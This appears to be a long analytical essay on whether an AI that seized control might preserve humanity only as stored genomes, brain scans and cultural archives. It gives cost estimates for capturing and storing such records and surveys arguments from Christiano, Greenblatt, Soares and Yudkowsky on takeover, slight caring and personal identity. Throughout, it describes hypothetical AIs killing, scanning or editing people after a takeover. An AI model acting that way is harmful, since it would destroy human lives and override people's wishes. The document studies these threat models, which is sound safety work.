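The main objection to calling a sample preservation is that it leaves out almost everyone. A sample of 10,000 includes only one in 830,000 of the people alive today. It can preserve humanity as a kind, but it doesn't preserve the individuals outside it. However well the AI chooses, a woman who is left out gains nothing from the inclusion of someone of her age, language and trade, who is even less like her than an identical twin would be.

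Someone who cares only about humanity as a kind can accept all of this. Everyone born before 1900 has died, and humanity continued because other people took their place. Someone who wants chess to survive does not mind which sets people play with, and an agent might likewise want humanity to survive without minding which people the sample includes.

Being killed to save resources is very different from dying of old age, but the difference lies in what happens to the people who die, and this agent's preference is about humanity, not those individuals. The agent could therefore consistently keep only a sample of people. This should worry anyone who hopes that an AI's faint concern for humanity would protect them personally, because such a concern protects only as many individuals as preserving humanity requires.

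The reply is weaker if the kind includes things that only large numbers of people can do. Ten thousand people could keep a few languages in daily use and play in an orchestra, but they could not populate Lagos, or staff every branch of medicine and still have enough farmers. An agent that counted such things as part of humanity would have to keep many millions of people, and perhaps most of those now alive.

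## What each record costs to make and keep

Larger samples and more detailed records cost more, and an agent with a weak preference will spend very little. The cost of a record has four parts. *Capture* means getting the information from people, for example by sequencing their DNA or scanning their brains. The *first copy* is the tape, disk or other medium that holds the data. *Upkeep* means replacing that medium as it wears out, and *revival* means running the decoder. Today's prices give a rough idea of how much machinery, energy and labour each part takes, though an AI that had taken over the world would not be buying them.

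### A terabyte in late 2026

Disk storage has become much more expensive. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, went through eight years of receipts for home servers. A 20-terabyte disk that cost $249.99 in November 2024 was priced at $549.99 two years later, an increase from $12.50 to $27.50 per terabyte. Shanklin (2026), in *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI*, attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres.

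Storage prices for businesses vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* cites a storage vendor's index from August 2026, in which a 30-terabyte hard disk costs $1,216 (about $40 per terabyte), up from $495 a year earlier, and a flash drive of the same size costs $22,600. Large customers with long contracts pay less. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of an earnings call by the disk maker Seagate, reports that the company shipped 220 exabytes in one quarter and took in $4.23 billion, an average of about $19 per terabyte (own calculation). Seagate has already committed most of its data-centre capacity through 2028.

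Tape is cheaper. A 40-terabyte cartridge went on sale in September 2026 for $494, or $12.35 per terabyte (Udinmwen 2026, *Data centers just got a storage option that laughs at hard drives*). The first-copy costs below all use this price. They exclude the tape drive, which costs thousands of dollars, but that matters only for very small records.

Storing everyone's genomes as 4-megabyte lists of differences from a reference costs about $410,000, at $12.35 per terabyte. The smallest version, which records only how each child's genome differs from the parents' stored genomes, costs $62. A one-petabyte record of one brain fills 25 cartridges and costs about $12,000, so records of everyone's brains would cost about $100 trillion (own calculations).

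Nobody could buy that much tape. Everyone's brain records would take up 8.3 yottabytes, about 500 times the world's present storage capacity. Tape makers shipped 160 exabytes in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Tape companies ship 160 exabytes of storage in 2025*), and the makers of disks and flash memory shipped about 2.6 zettabytes. At those rates, the whole industry would need about 3,000 years to make enough storage. If its shipments grew by about 25% a year, as Seagate expects for its own data-centre shipments, it would need only about 30 years (own calculations).

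### Capturing genomes

Sequencing everyone's DNA costs far more than storing the result. In 2025 Ultima Genomics, an American maker of sequencing machines, advertised a price of $80 per genome. This covers ordinary sequencing, which misses some repetitive regions, but not sample collection. At that price, sequencing 8.3 billion genomes would cost $664 billion, about 1.6 million times as much as storing them as lists of differences (own calculation).

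Compression does not reduce the cost of sequencing. The AI can store a girl's genome in 600 bytes if it has her parents' genomes, but it still has to sequence her DNA to find out which pieces she inherited.

An AI could avoid most of the expense by keeping cells and sequencing them later, if ever. Hospitals in many countries already dry a few drops of each newborn's blood on filter paper. If collecting a sample like that cost $1 per person, sampling everyone alive would cost $8.3 billion. One cell's worth of DNA from each person would weigh only about 55 milligrams in total (own calculations). But dried blood decays, and the AI can't check or copy it as easily as a file.

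### Capturing brains

Brain mapping has become much cheaper per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, shows the cost heading towards about $1 by 2030.

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, or $86 billion at $1 per neuron (own calculation). The zebrafish price is probably too low for people, because human neurons are larger and have longer branches to trace. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) instead scales up a plan for the mouse brain by volume and estimates $20 trillion to $59 trillion for one human brain. That is about $230 to $690 per neuron (own calculation).

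Most of that money would pay for proofreading, which takes over 97% of the mouse plan's budget. Collins and colleagues describe a program called RoboEM that corrects tracing errors about as accurately as human annotators at a four-hundredth of the cost. If all proofreading became that cheap, the estimate for a human brain would fall to $0.6–1.9 trillion (own calculation).

The microscopes are a smaller expense. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. One of the fastest models that Collins and colleagues compared costs about $500,000, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion (own calculation). Collins and colleagues put the cost of storing the raw images while software traces the neurons at $2.26 billion, using the 2023 disk price of $11 per terabyte. At the November 2026 retail price, the same disks would cost about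 $5.7 billion (own calculation). An AI could avoid most of this storage cost by compressing the images as they came in.

Preserving a brain without scanning it is far cheaper. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, has charged about $80,000 to preserve and store a person's head. At that price, preserving the heads of 8.3 billion people would cost $664 trillion, a little over six years of the world's economic output, while mapping their brains at $1 per neuron would cost about 7 million years of output (own calculations). An AI that had to act quickly could therefore preserve brains first and scan them once it had better machines.

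These dollar figures leave out the harm to the people being recorded. Slicing up someone's brain kills them, and an AI with the species reading of its preference would have no reason to count that death as a harm.

### Capturing culture

A cultural corpus costs little to capture because most of it is already digital. The Internet Archive's 210 petabytes would fit on 5,250 tapes costing $2.6 million. At the advertised 400 megabytes a second, filling one tape takes about 28 hours, so 200 drives could copy the whole archive in about a month. Storing all published books on tape would cost about $3,200, and storing the text of the English Wikipedia would cost 25 cents (own calculations).

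The parts that nobody has recorded would take the most work to preserve. Two-hour interviews with 10,000 people would take 20,000 hours of their time, but the transcripts would fit into 400 megabytes of tape, which costs half a cent (own calculation). Scanning old letters, or filming a craft closely enough for someone to learn it, would also take far more work than storing the result.

### DNA and glass

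Tape is cheap but heavy. A cartridge weighs about 200 grams, so one person's 25 cartridges weigh 5 kilograms, several times as much as the brain recorded on them. Tapes for everyone would weigh about 42 million tonnes (own calculations).

DNA is the densest storage medium used so far. At two bits per base pair, a gram could in principle hold about 230 exabytes (own calculation). In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in synthetic DNA and recovered them perfectly at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. This is about a thousandth of the theoretical limit, mainly because reading the data requires many copies of each strand. At that density, everyone's brain records would still weigh only about 39 tonnes, about as much as a loaded lorry (own calculation).

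The main obstacle to storing data in DNA is the cost of writing it. Erlich and Zielinski paid $7,000 to synthesise DNA holding about 2 megabytes, or $3.5 billion per terabyte, about 280 million times the price of tape. At that rate, the five-terabyte genome record would cost $17.5 billion to write (own calculations). Synthesis has become cheaper since, but it still costs far more than tape.

Copying DNA is much easier than writing it, since ordinary laboratory enzymes can make millions of copies of a strand in a few hours. An AI that wanted thousands of backups might find DNA a good choice once it had paid for the first one. DNA can also last a long time in the cold. Scientists have read DNA about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland, though the fragments were short and damaged.

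Glass lasts longer at room temperature. Microsoft's Project Silica uses lasers to write data inside glass plates, and its researchers expect the data to last more than 10,000 years. They reported in 2026 that a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick could hold 4.8 terabytes. Such a plate weighs about 63 grams, so it holds less than half as much per gram as tape. Each laser beam writes about 3 megabytes a second, so one beam would take more than two weeks to fill a plate (own calculations). Microsoft does not sell the plates, so they have no market price. The crystal in the Austrian salt mine uses a related technology.

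### The bill for each record

The table uses $80 per genome, $1 per neuron, $12.35 per terabyte, 215 petabytes per gram of DNA and one petabyte per brain. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Record | Size | Capture | First copy on tape | Mass in DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's genomes, as differences from a reference | 33 petabytes | $664 billion | $410,000 | 0.15 grams |
| One connectome | 1 petabyte | $86 billion | $12,000 | 5 milligrams |
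| Everyone's connectomes | 8.3 yottabytes | $710 million trillion | $100 trillion | 39 tonnes |
| Internet Archive | 210 petabytes | little beyond copying | $2.6 million | 1 gram |
| Genomes of 10,000 people | 40 gigabytes | $800,000 | 50 cents | 0.2 micrograms |
| Connectomes of 10,000 people | 10 exabytes | $860 trillion | $120 million | 47 grams |

The brain figures are the least certain because they depend on a price per neuron that nobody has yet achieved. At the zebrafish price, they would be 100 times higher. But mass production might bring the price far below $1, since an AI could reuse the equipment it built for one brain on the next.

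### Keeping the data readable

No tape or disk lasts forever, so the AI has to keep replacing them. The average yearly cost is

upkeep per year = size × price per terabyte ÷ life of the medium in years

Tape makers promise that their tapes will last about 30 years. Kretzschmar replaces disks often enough that almost none is older than five years. At those lifetimes, storing a terabyte costs about 41 cents a year on tape and $5.50 a year on disk, not counting electricity, buildings and repairs. On tape, everyone's genomes would cost about $14,000 a year to keep, and everyone's brain records would cost about $3.4 trillion a year (own calculations).

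Disks also use power while they spin. If a 20-terabyte disk uses 7 watts, the disks holding everyone's brain records would need about 2.9 trillion watts, more than four-fifths of the electricity the world now generates (own calculation). A tape on a shelf uses none, but somebody has to keep a drive that can read it. The newest drives cannot read cartridges from earlier generations.

Backups multiply all these costs. A thousand copies of everyone's genome would cost $410 million on tape, which is affordable, but a thousand copies of everyone's brain records would cost as much as the world produces in a thousand years (own calculations). Over very long periods, glass or cold DNA would probably be cheaper than tape, because the AI would rarely have to rewrite the data.

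### Bringing people back

An agent that only wants facts to stay available can skip revival. For any other agent, revival could easily cost more than storage.

People grown from genomes would have to be raised from childhood. In 2022 economists at the Brookings Institution estimated that a middle-income American couple spends about $310,000 to raise a child to age 17. At that price, raising a founding population of 10,000 would cost $3.1 billion (own calculation), not counting artificial wombs or the research to make them work. Robots might raise the children for less, but the children would still need food, space and many years of attention.

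Zanichelli and colleagues say that running an emulation of a whole human brain in real time, with realistic biological detail, would take an exascale computer, which performs at least a billion billion operations a second. They describe a simplified simulation with 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that speed, an emulated person would take two to four months to live through one day.

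The first exascale computers use about 20 megawatts each. Running one for each of 8.3 billion people would take about 166 million billion watts, nearly as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, a millionth of what one of these computers uses (own calculations). With today's hardware, keeping someone alive uses far less energy than emulating them. Emulations would save energy only on much more efficient computers, which an AI that had taken over might well be able to build.

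### What a hundred dollars buys

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which puts the total at about $100 trillion a year. Buying enough tape for everyone's brain records would use all of that, if that much tape existed.

One year's $100 buys about 8 terabytes of tape, enough for the five-terabyte genome record. It buys only 3.6 terabytes of disk at the November 2026 price, so the shortage has made that record too expensive to store on disk with this budget (own calculations). Adding the genomes of everyone's dead ancestors brings the record to about 70 terabytes, which costs $860 on tape.

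The budget renews every year, so an agent can build up a collection over time. If tapes last 30 years, $100 a year can maintain about 240 terabytes indefinitely. That is enough for the 70-terabyte genealogy or nearly all published books, but not for a one-petabyte connectome, whose upkeep alone costs about $410 a year (own calculations).

The same $100 would pay to sequence only one person's genome. Saving for one connectome at $1 per neuron would take 860 million years. An agent with this budget could keep a genome record made by someone else, but could not make one itself.

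A budget of a billionth, or $100,000 a year, would pay to sequence 2,300 randomly chosen people in less than two years. That sample would have a 99% chance of including any given gene variant found on one in a thousand copies of the gene. Paying for one connectome would still take 860,000 years (own calculations).

### When the budget is a star

These sums are for an agent about as rich as humanity is today. The AI in Christiano's argument would be far richer. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, so an AI that collected all of it and gave humans a trillionth would supply them with about 20 times the energy they use now (own calculation).

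Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compares the options for such an AI in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Keeping people physically alive would slow industrial growth, probably by less than a month, and that delay is probably the main disadvantage for the AI. An AI could keep people alive in a shelter while wrecking the Earth. Preserving the Earth as well would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth of what AIs eventually control. Keeping people only as *uploads* (running emulations) might take about a trillionth.

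If those figures are right, switching from a preserved Earth to uploads saves at most 0.999 billionths of the AI's resources. A record that nobody runs would save slightly more, but never more than the original billionth. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humanity would gain almost nothing by choosing the record, and it might prefer living people for even a slight reason, such as their wish to stay alive.

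An AI's spending limit could fall between the two figures, though. An AI willing to spend exactly one ten-billionth would have a hundred times what uploads require, but perhaps not enough to keep Earth intact. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth on keeping humans alive.

Greenblatt also lists circumstances in which a little concern would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to it, since people and organisations are bad at looking after tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. A record is most attractive to an AI that is short of time, because an impatient or racing AI without time to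 protect the Earth might still be able to collect blood samples, copy the Internet Archive and perhaps even freeze some brains.

### Shares and absolute amounts

One commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Even if preserving the Earth required giving up just one galaxy out of a billion, an AI could do a great deal with that galaxy's hundred billion stars. The commenter compared this to valuing peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Someone with those values would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

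The disagreement comes down to how an agent's satisfaction grows with its resources. Suppose an agent gains the same amount from every galaxy, and values humanity's survival as much as a thousand stars. It will not give up a galaxy to save the Earth, however many galaxies it has. Now suppose that its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling is worth the same to it. Losing one galaxy in a billion then costs it

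ln(1,000,000,000) − ln(999,999,999) ≈ 0.000000001

It will spare the Earth if it values humanity at more than that (own calculation). The commenter thought that people who argue from tiny shares assume something like this second agent without saying so.

Greenblatt denied relying on diminishing returns. By slight caring, Greenblatt meant caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth, even after learning how much that share could buy. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, because they care about leaving existing beings alone as well as about how matter could be arranged. Other commenters doubted that AIs would share this trait. One thought it suited people, whose motives compete like members of a parliament, better than AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Another argued that ignoring the size of the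 stakes would badly damage an advanced mind's abilities in general.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that misaligned AI would kill everyone, made a similar point in a 2024 essay about sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was about $77, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because it was a tiny part of his wealth. A small share is therefore not a reason to give by itself. The example is less relevant to an AI that does care a little, since Arnault might well pay $77 for something he wanted.

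Even an AI that gives each of its interests a share of its resources could have too many interests. One commenter suggested that it might care about a huge number of other things as much as it cares about humans. If it had a billion such interests and gave each a billionth of its resources, it would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would have to reduce every share or drop some interests entirely.

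Nobody knows whether a powerful AI would value resources as a share of the total or in absolute amounts. Keeping records instead of living people would save too little to matter much to an AI that valued shares, but the saving could decide the choice for one that valued absolute amounts. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post allowed each living human 100 times their body weight in matter and estimated that this matter, as an efficient computer, could perform about 10^39 operations per second. For 8.3 billion people, that allowance would come to about 66 billion tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes for everyone's brain records in DNA (own calculation). An AI that valued every extra tonne equally would have a strong reason to keep the records and use the rest of the matter for something else, unless its preference required people to be alive.

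## Whether a record that nobody revives satisfies the preference

An AI could store every genome, brain and book perfectly and still leave no people alive. Whether that counts as preserving humanity depends partly on what a species or a person needs to continue existing. Conservationists have had to settle this question for other species, because they keep some plants only as seeds and at least one animal only as frozen cells.

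### Seeds, embryos and files

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, classes a species as Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", according to Arnold Arboretum's *gradations of extinction*. For forecasts, IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) define extinction as a population of zero, counting young as well as breeding adults. Forecasters can set a higher threshold if their model leaves out the problems specific to very small populations. For example, a model that tracks only females should count the species as extinct once one female is left.

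A DNA sequence on a disk is not an individual, so humanity would be extinct by this definition if only genome files remained. Dormant organisms are harder to classify. In 2012 Russian scientists reported growing fertile campion plants from fruit tissue that had been frozen in Siberian ground for about 30,000 years. The species still grows wild, but if it had survived only in the frozen tissue, a botanist who declared it extinct would have been wrong. In Northeastern University's *3Qs*, the philosopher Ronald Sandler says that extinction occurs when a species has no living members left. That doesn't make dormant organisms easy to classify either, because a frozen seed shows almost no sign of life but has not died.

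In 2019, IUCN changed how it classifies plants that survive only as seeds. *Extinct, or 'just' extinct in the wild?* (Dalrymple, 2019) explains that a plant that survived only in botanic gardens used to count as Extinct in the Wild, while one that survived only in a seed bank might count as Extinct. Sarah Dalrymple and Thomas Abeli objected to the difference, and IUCN now allows seeds and spores to count as Extinct in the Wild on two conditions. They must be viable and adequately stored, and somebody must have developed "effective protocols" for growing them into plants that can reproduce and for returning the species to its habitat.

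The second condition requires a decoder, so a jar of viable seeds that nobody knows how to germinate would not meet it. But the rule doesn't require anyone to plan to grow the seeds. The rule applies only to plants and fungi, but by the same standard, an AI with frozen human embryos and a tested way of raising them would have kept humanity from going extinct, even if it never thawed one.

Novak (2018), in *De-Extinction*, makes a similar argument for animals. Every animal that reproduces sexually starts as a single cell, so Novak counts any frozen cell that could still develop into an animal as an individual of its species. By this count, the Pyrenean ibex, whose only clone died minutes after birth, has no adults but several million single-celled members in freezers. Novak calls such a species "evolutionarily torpid" rather than extinct, because it has stopped reproducing, and therefore evolving,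 but could start again.

Counting ordinary body cells as individuals seems implausible. A living woman has trillions of cells, and nobody counts them as people, even though cloning might one day turn some of them into babies. A frozen embryo is a much stronger candidate, because it will develop by itself once it is in a womb. In 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years.

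Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, would treat that boy very differently from a child grown from a file. They think of a species as a lineage, a population that continues through time by descent, and of extinction as the end of the lineage. A frozen embryo is a stage in the lineage's own development, so growing it amounts to delayed reproduction. Animals with genomes synthesised from stored sequences would be "newly assembled from preserved information", however accurate the sequences. Davinack and Daniels use the term *lineage–genome conflation* for treating a reconstructed genome as if it were the lineage.

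Part of their case would not apply to an AI that had sequenced everyone's genome. They point out that one genome, or a few, cannot reproduce a population's variety and structure, but 8.3 billion genomes with the family tree would contain nearly all of that. The record would lack only the unbroken chain of living cells.

Whether the chain matters depends on what kind of thing a species is. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, so if all the gold in the universe disappeared, someone could make more. Many philosophers of biology, following David Hull, think a species is more like a particular person or nation than like gold. On this view, a species has a beginning and an end, and nothing that appears after the end can be the same species. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, report that philosophers have for decades regarded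 bringing back a species as incoherent, but they themselves find the arguments for that position "at best inconclusive".

Defenders of de-extinction use IVF to argue that human help does not break the line of descent, since a baby conceived in a dish is human even though technicians took part in its conception. The comparison works well for frozen embryos but is less convincing for files, because in IVF living cells pass from the parents to the child. A child synthesised from a file would be causally linked to earlier humans only through information read from their cells.

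Siipi and Finkelman (2017), in *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, set out four ways of describing animals that scientists have brought back:

- They are copies and do not belong to the original species.
- They belong to the original species, which nevertheless remains extinct.
- They show that the species never went extinct.
- They reverse a real extinction.

The second description is incompatible with every concept of species that Siipi and Finkelman consider. None of the four descriptions fits every concept of species and extinction, so the right one depends on which concepts one starts with.

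An AI that wants the human species to be able to exist again might define humans by their physical makeup, as gold is defined, or as a lineage. A genome file and a decoder are enough under the first definition but not the second. The AI doesn't have to choose between them, because a few thousand frozen embryos would fit in a single tank of liquid nitrogen and would satisfy both definitions for as long as they stayed viable.

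### One person, stored or copied

Growing an embryo doesn't bring back anyone who has died. An AI that wants existing people to continue would have to rely on brain records, and philosophers disagree about whether a person could continue through a record.

On the *psychological-continuity* view, which goes back to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the right mental links connect them. Derek Parfit worked out a precise version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Remembering an experience is one direct link, and carrying out an earlier intention is another. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. They are continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them, so an old woman can be the same person as a girl whose life she has completely forgotten.

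Parfit added that the links must have the right kind of cause. On the strictest version, only the normal working of the same brain counts, which rules out emulations. On looser versions, any reliable cause is enough, so an accurate scan followed by an accurate emulation would qualify.

On the *bodily* view, a person is a living organism (or, in some versions, enough of a working brain) and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. A perfect copy of someone's mind would be a different person who remembered the original person's life. The table compares this view with a loose version of psychological continuity.

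| What happens to her | Psychological continuity | Bodily view |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons cool her until her brain falls silent, then rewarm her | She survives | She survives |
| An AI vitrifies her brain and later gets it working again | She survives | She may survive, since it is the same brain |
| An AI destroys her brain in scanning it and never runs the record | Nobody exists later who could be her | She is dead |
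| An AI runs the record once | She survives as an emulation | She is dead, and the emulation is someone new |
| An AI runs the record twice at once | Neither emulation is her, on the usual version | She is dead, and there are two new people |

Even on the view more favorable to emulations, a record that nobody runs is not a surviving person. Continuity relates a person at one time to a person at a later time, and if nobody ever runs the record, there is no later person. A defender could say at most that the recorded person's life might resume. The surgical patient is in a similar position while her brain is inactive, but her body is still there and her doctors are about to wake her.

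Two copies raise a different problem. Suppose an AI runs her record on two computers, and each emulation remembers her childhood equally well. If both are her, they must be the same person, yet one might learn Finnish while the other learns Yoruba. There is also no reason to say that only one of them is her. Most defenders of psychological continuity therefore add that it preserves identity only when it does not branch. But then whether the first emulation is her depends on whether somebody has switched on a second one in another building, which seems absurd.

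Parfit concluded that a person who is copied should care about having someone continuous with her in the future, rather than about identity, and two copies give her that twice. David Lewis suggested that there had been two people all along, who shared one life until the copying. An AI could avoid the problem of duplicates by never running more than one emulation of anybody. It could still keep a thousand backups, because copies of a file do not branch into different lives until someone runs them.

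Philosophers don't agree on any of this. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 44% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, and 19% towards a biological one. But when asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 54% thought the person would die and 28% thought they would survive.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts uploading someone as death unless they consent or would be fine with it on reflection, but does not try to settle the metaphysics. Someone who would be fine with the upload itself but would strongly dislike what happened to them afterwards still counts as dead. People also count as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

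This rule can classify physically identical events in opposite ways. If an AI scans and emulates two sisters on the same afternoon, and only one would have accepted it, then that sister is alive and the other is dead. The rule is odd as an account of what a person is, but it makes more sense as an account of what it would be wrong to do to someone. It also assumes that the emulation runs, so it doesn't cover a scan that is stored but never run, since a woman who would be happy to wake up in a computer has not agreed to permanent storage.

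Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years, and he treats people uploaded against their will as dead but not those uploaded willingly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask whether humanity would be extinct if emulations kept running after the last biological human was gone. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer would hardly affect most current work on preventing extinction, though they say it could become important later.

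By IUCN's count, humanity would be extinct, since the population of *Homo sapiens* would be zero. On the psychological view of personal identity, however, everyone whose mind was recorded might still be alive. A genome record could bring back the species without bringing back anyone who had belonged to it.

### Caring what people want

An AI would apply a test like Greenblatt's only if it cared what people would accept. Christiano thinks some AIs might care. In another LessWrong exchange with Soares, he said that humans care slightly about the preferences of weak creatures, and that this differs from liking how the creatures look. People who only liked how cows look could replace them with highly optimised cow-shaped objects, but Christiano thinks people also care a little about real cows "getting what they actually want". He called this kindness, meaning concern for whatever weak agents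 happen to exist.

Christiano used humans as evidence that concern for the preferences of weak agents is not a fluke. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting those preferences.

This motive is close to the wishes reading, and most archives would fail to satisfy it too, because few people would tell an AI that they want to exist only as a file. The exceptions include some people who have paid to have their brains preserved, and many others who want their work or their language to outlast them.

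Soares renamed the motive *pseudokindness* because he thought "kindness" brought in too many assumptions. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, there was a decent chance that existing humans would have an enjoyable future. But he thought most ways of satisfying preferences would go badly. If an AI granted people's wishes, only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they were wiser, and these can be very different. Soares asked what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether satisfying the baby's preferences would include letting it grow up.

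He also doubted that humans set the example Christiano described. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires, because people want that for others whether or not they have asked for it.

Christiano replied that ordinary people trying to help a creature notice when it hates the help, and try something else. They can avoid killing it without a theory of what it would want after perfect reflection. Soares worried less about creatures that object than about creatures that approve of every small step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant asked why an AI that was unsure how to help would not just leave people alone.

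On whether an AI would kill people, Christiano seems to have the better argument. Wanting to stay alive is among the simplest and most common human preferences, and an AI would need a very strange way of inferring preferences to miss it. Soares's examples are mainly about what happens to people afterwards. During the exchange, he became slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

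Yudkowsky and Soares have since developed the point about warping in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They return to Soares's earlier comparison with people who would preserve nature but remove its cruelties. They argue that an AI's wish to preserve humans would likewise have to coexist with its other preferences, and that it would probably have "some edits it wants to make to those humans".

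In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI decides that it cannot spare much matter for people, so it digitises everybody's brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment become its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not predicting this, only illustrating that many ways of caring slightly about people turn out badly.

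The argument about edits applies to some records more than others. An AI that stores an exact copy of a brain has no need to edit it, since changing the file would be extra work, though it could make edits when it revives the person. But a compressed record has to leave something out, and the AI's other preferences could influence what it treats as unimportant. For example, an AI that disliked quarrelling might leave out the details that give a woman her temper.

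The argument also assumes that the AI has opinions about what humans should be like. An AI whose only wish about people was to leave them as it found them would have no reason to edit them. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably not, on reflection, keep such specific preferences about people alive now. Another participant in the pseudokindness thread expected even heavily optimised humans to be people in the ways that matter.

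### A plan to revive, or only the possibility

Whether storage counts as a pause or an ending depends largely on whether anyone will revive the people stored. An AI might keep a record along with a firm plan to revive the people in it, including a tested decoder, a date and the resources to look after them. It might keep the record and the decoder but not intend to use them. Or it might keep only the record, with no decoder and no plan to build one.

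A record without a decoder or a plan for revival is only a document about humanity. It would be enough for an AI that wanted just the facts, as a museum skeleton is enough for someone who wants to know how big a dodo was. But the people it describes have no future unless an outsider supplies everything that is missing.

Keeping a decoder does more, and IUCN asks for nothing beyond that for seeds. Possibility has to mean practical possibility here, because an AI typing random letters could in theory produce a human genome without any record. The odds against that are so enormous that it would be silly to say humanity survived as a possibility. IUCN avoids this problem by requiring a method that works.

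But a working method can go unused for ever. Suppose that in each century there is a probability r that the AI revives the people in a record, and a probability l that it loses the record first. Over unlimited time,

chance of revival = r ÷ (r + l)

If r is 0.1% and l is 1%, the people have about a 9% chance of living again. Moving the record to a medium that is a hundred times safer raises this to 91%. If the AI will never choose to revive anyone, r is zero and so is the chance of revival, even if the record lasts for billions of years. At the original rate of loss, a firm plan to revive people in 200 years would give them a 98% chance of living again (own calculations).

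Whether an AI would later revive people it had stored depends on why it stored them instead of keeping them alive. An AI that was racing its rivals, or could not wait a month to protect the Earth, would have had a temporary reason. Once the race was over, living people would take up only a tiny share of what it owned, and it might well bring them back. An AI that stored people because it always had a better use for the matter would still have one a million years later, so its plan to revive them would be unreliable.

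Even a revival plan that was certain to succeed would leave a period with no living humans. An AI that wanted people to exist at every moment would have failed as soon as that period began. An AI that wanted humanity to have a long future might not mind the gap. One that wanted humans only to remain possible would have no reason to revive anyone, because the record would already satisfy its preference.

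### "Killed" or "kept as brain scans"

People who warn about AI often say that it would kill everyone, and some of their critics want them to mention that it might store copies of people's brains. Soares said he usually hadn't because most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. They would say that they had died if an AI destroyed their bodies, stored a backup of their brains and later ran it. He also thought such outcomes unlikely. His exchange with Christiano partly persuaded him that leaving them out could mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote to say that a simulation of a dead person might run again one day.

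In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that most reasonable people would consider being kept as a brain scan, which the AI could treat however it chose, equivalent to being killed or worse. They would see the distinction as nitpicking. Others replied that "killed" and "killed or worse" are different claims, and that anyone who makes the first should be able to defend it. They added that critics such as Greenblatt mostly had living people in mind, not scans.

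Being scanned could turn out better or worse for a person than being killed outright. Kind aliens might find the scan and give her a good life, or an AI might run it over and over in experiments. Death rules out both outcomes, so whether she would rather be scanned or killed depends on who she expects to hold the scan and what they would do with it. If nobody ever runs it, she experiences no more than she would if she had been killed.

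Christiano thought the distinction mattered mainly for an AI willing to spend around a trillionth of its resources on people. If it would spend a billionth, he did not think humans had to die at all. A participant in the later discussion thought an AI that cared enough to save brain scans should be willing to keep the people alive, especially since most of them would say very clearly that they preferred it. But an AI that only wanted the data would have no reason to ask people what they preferred.
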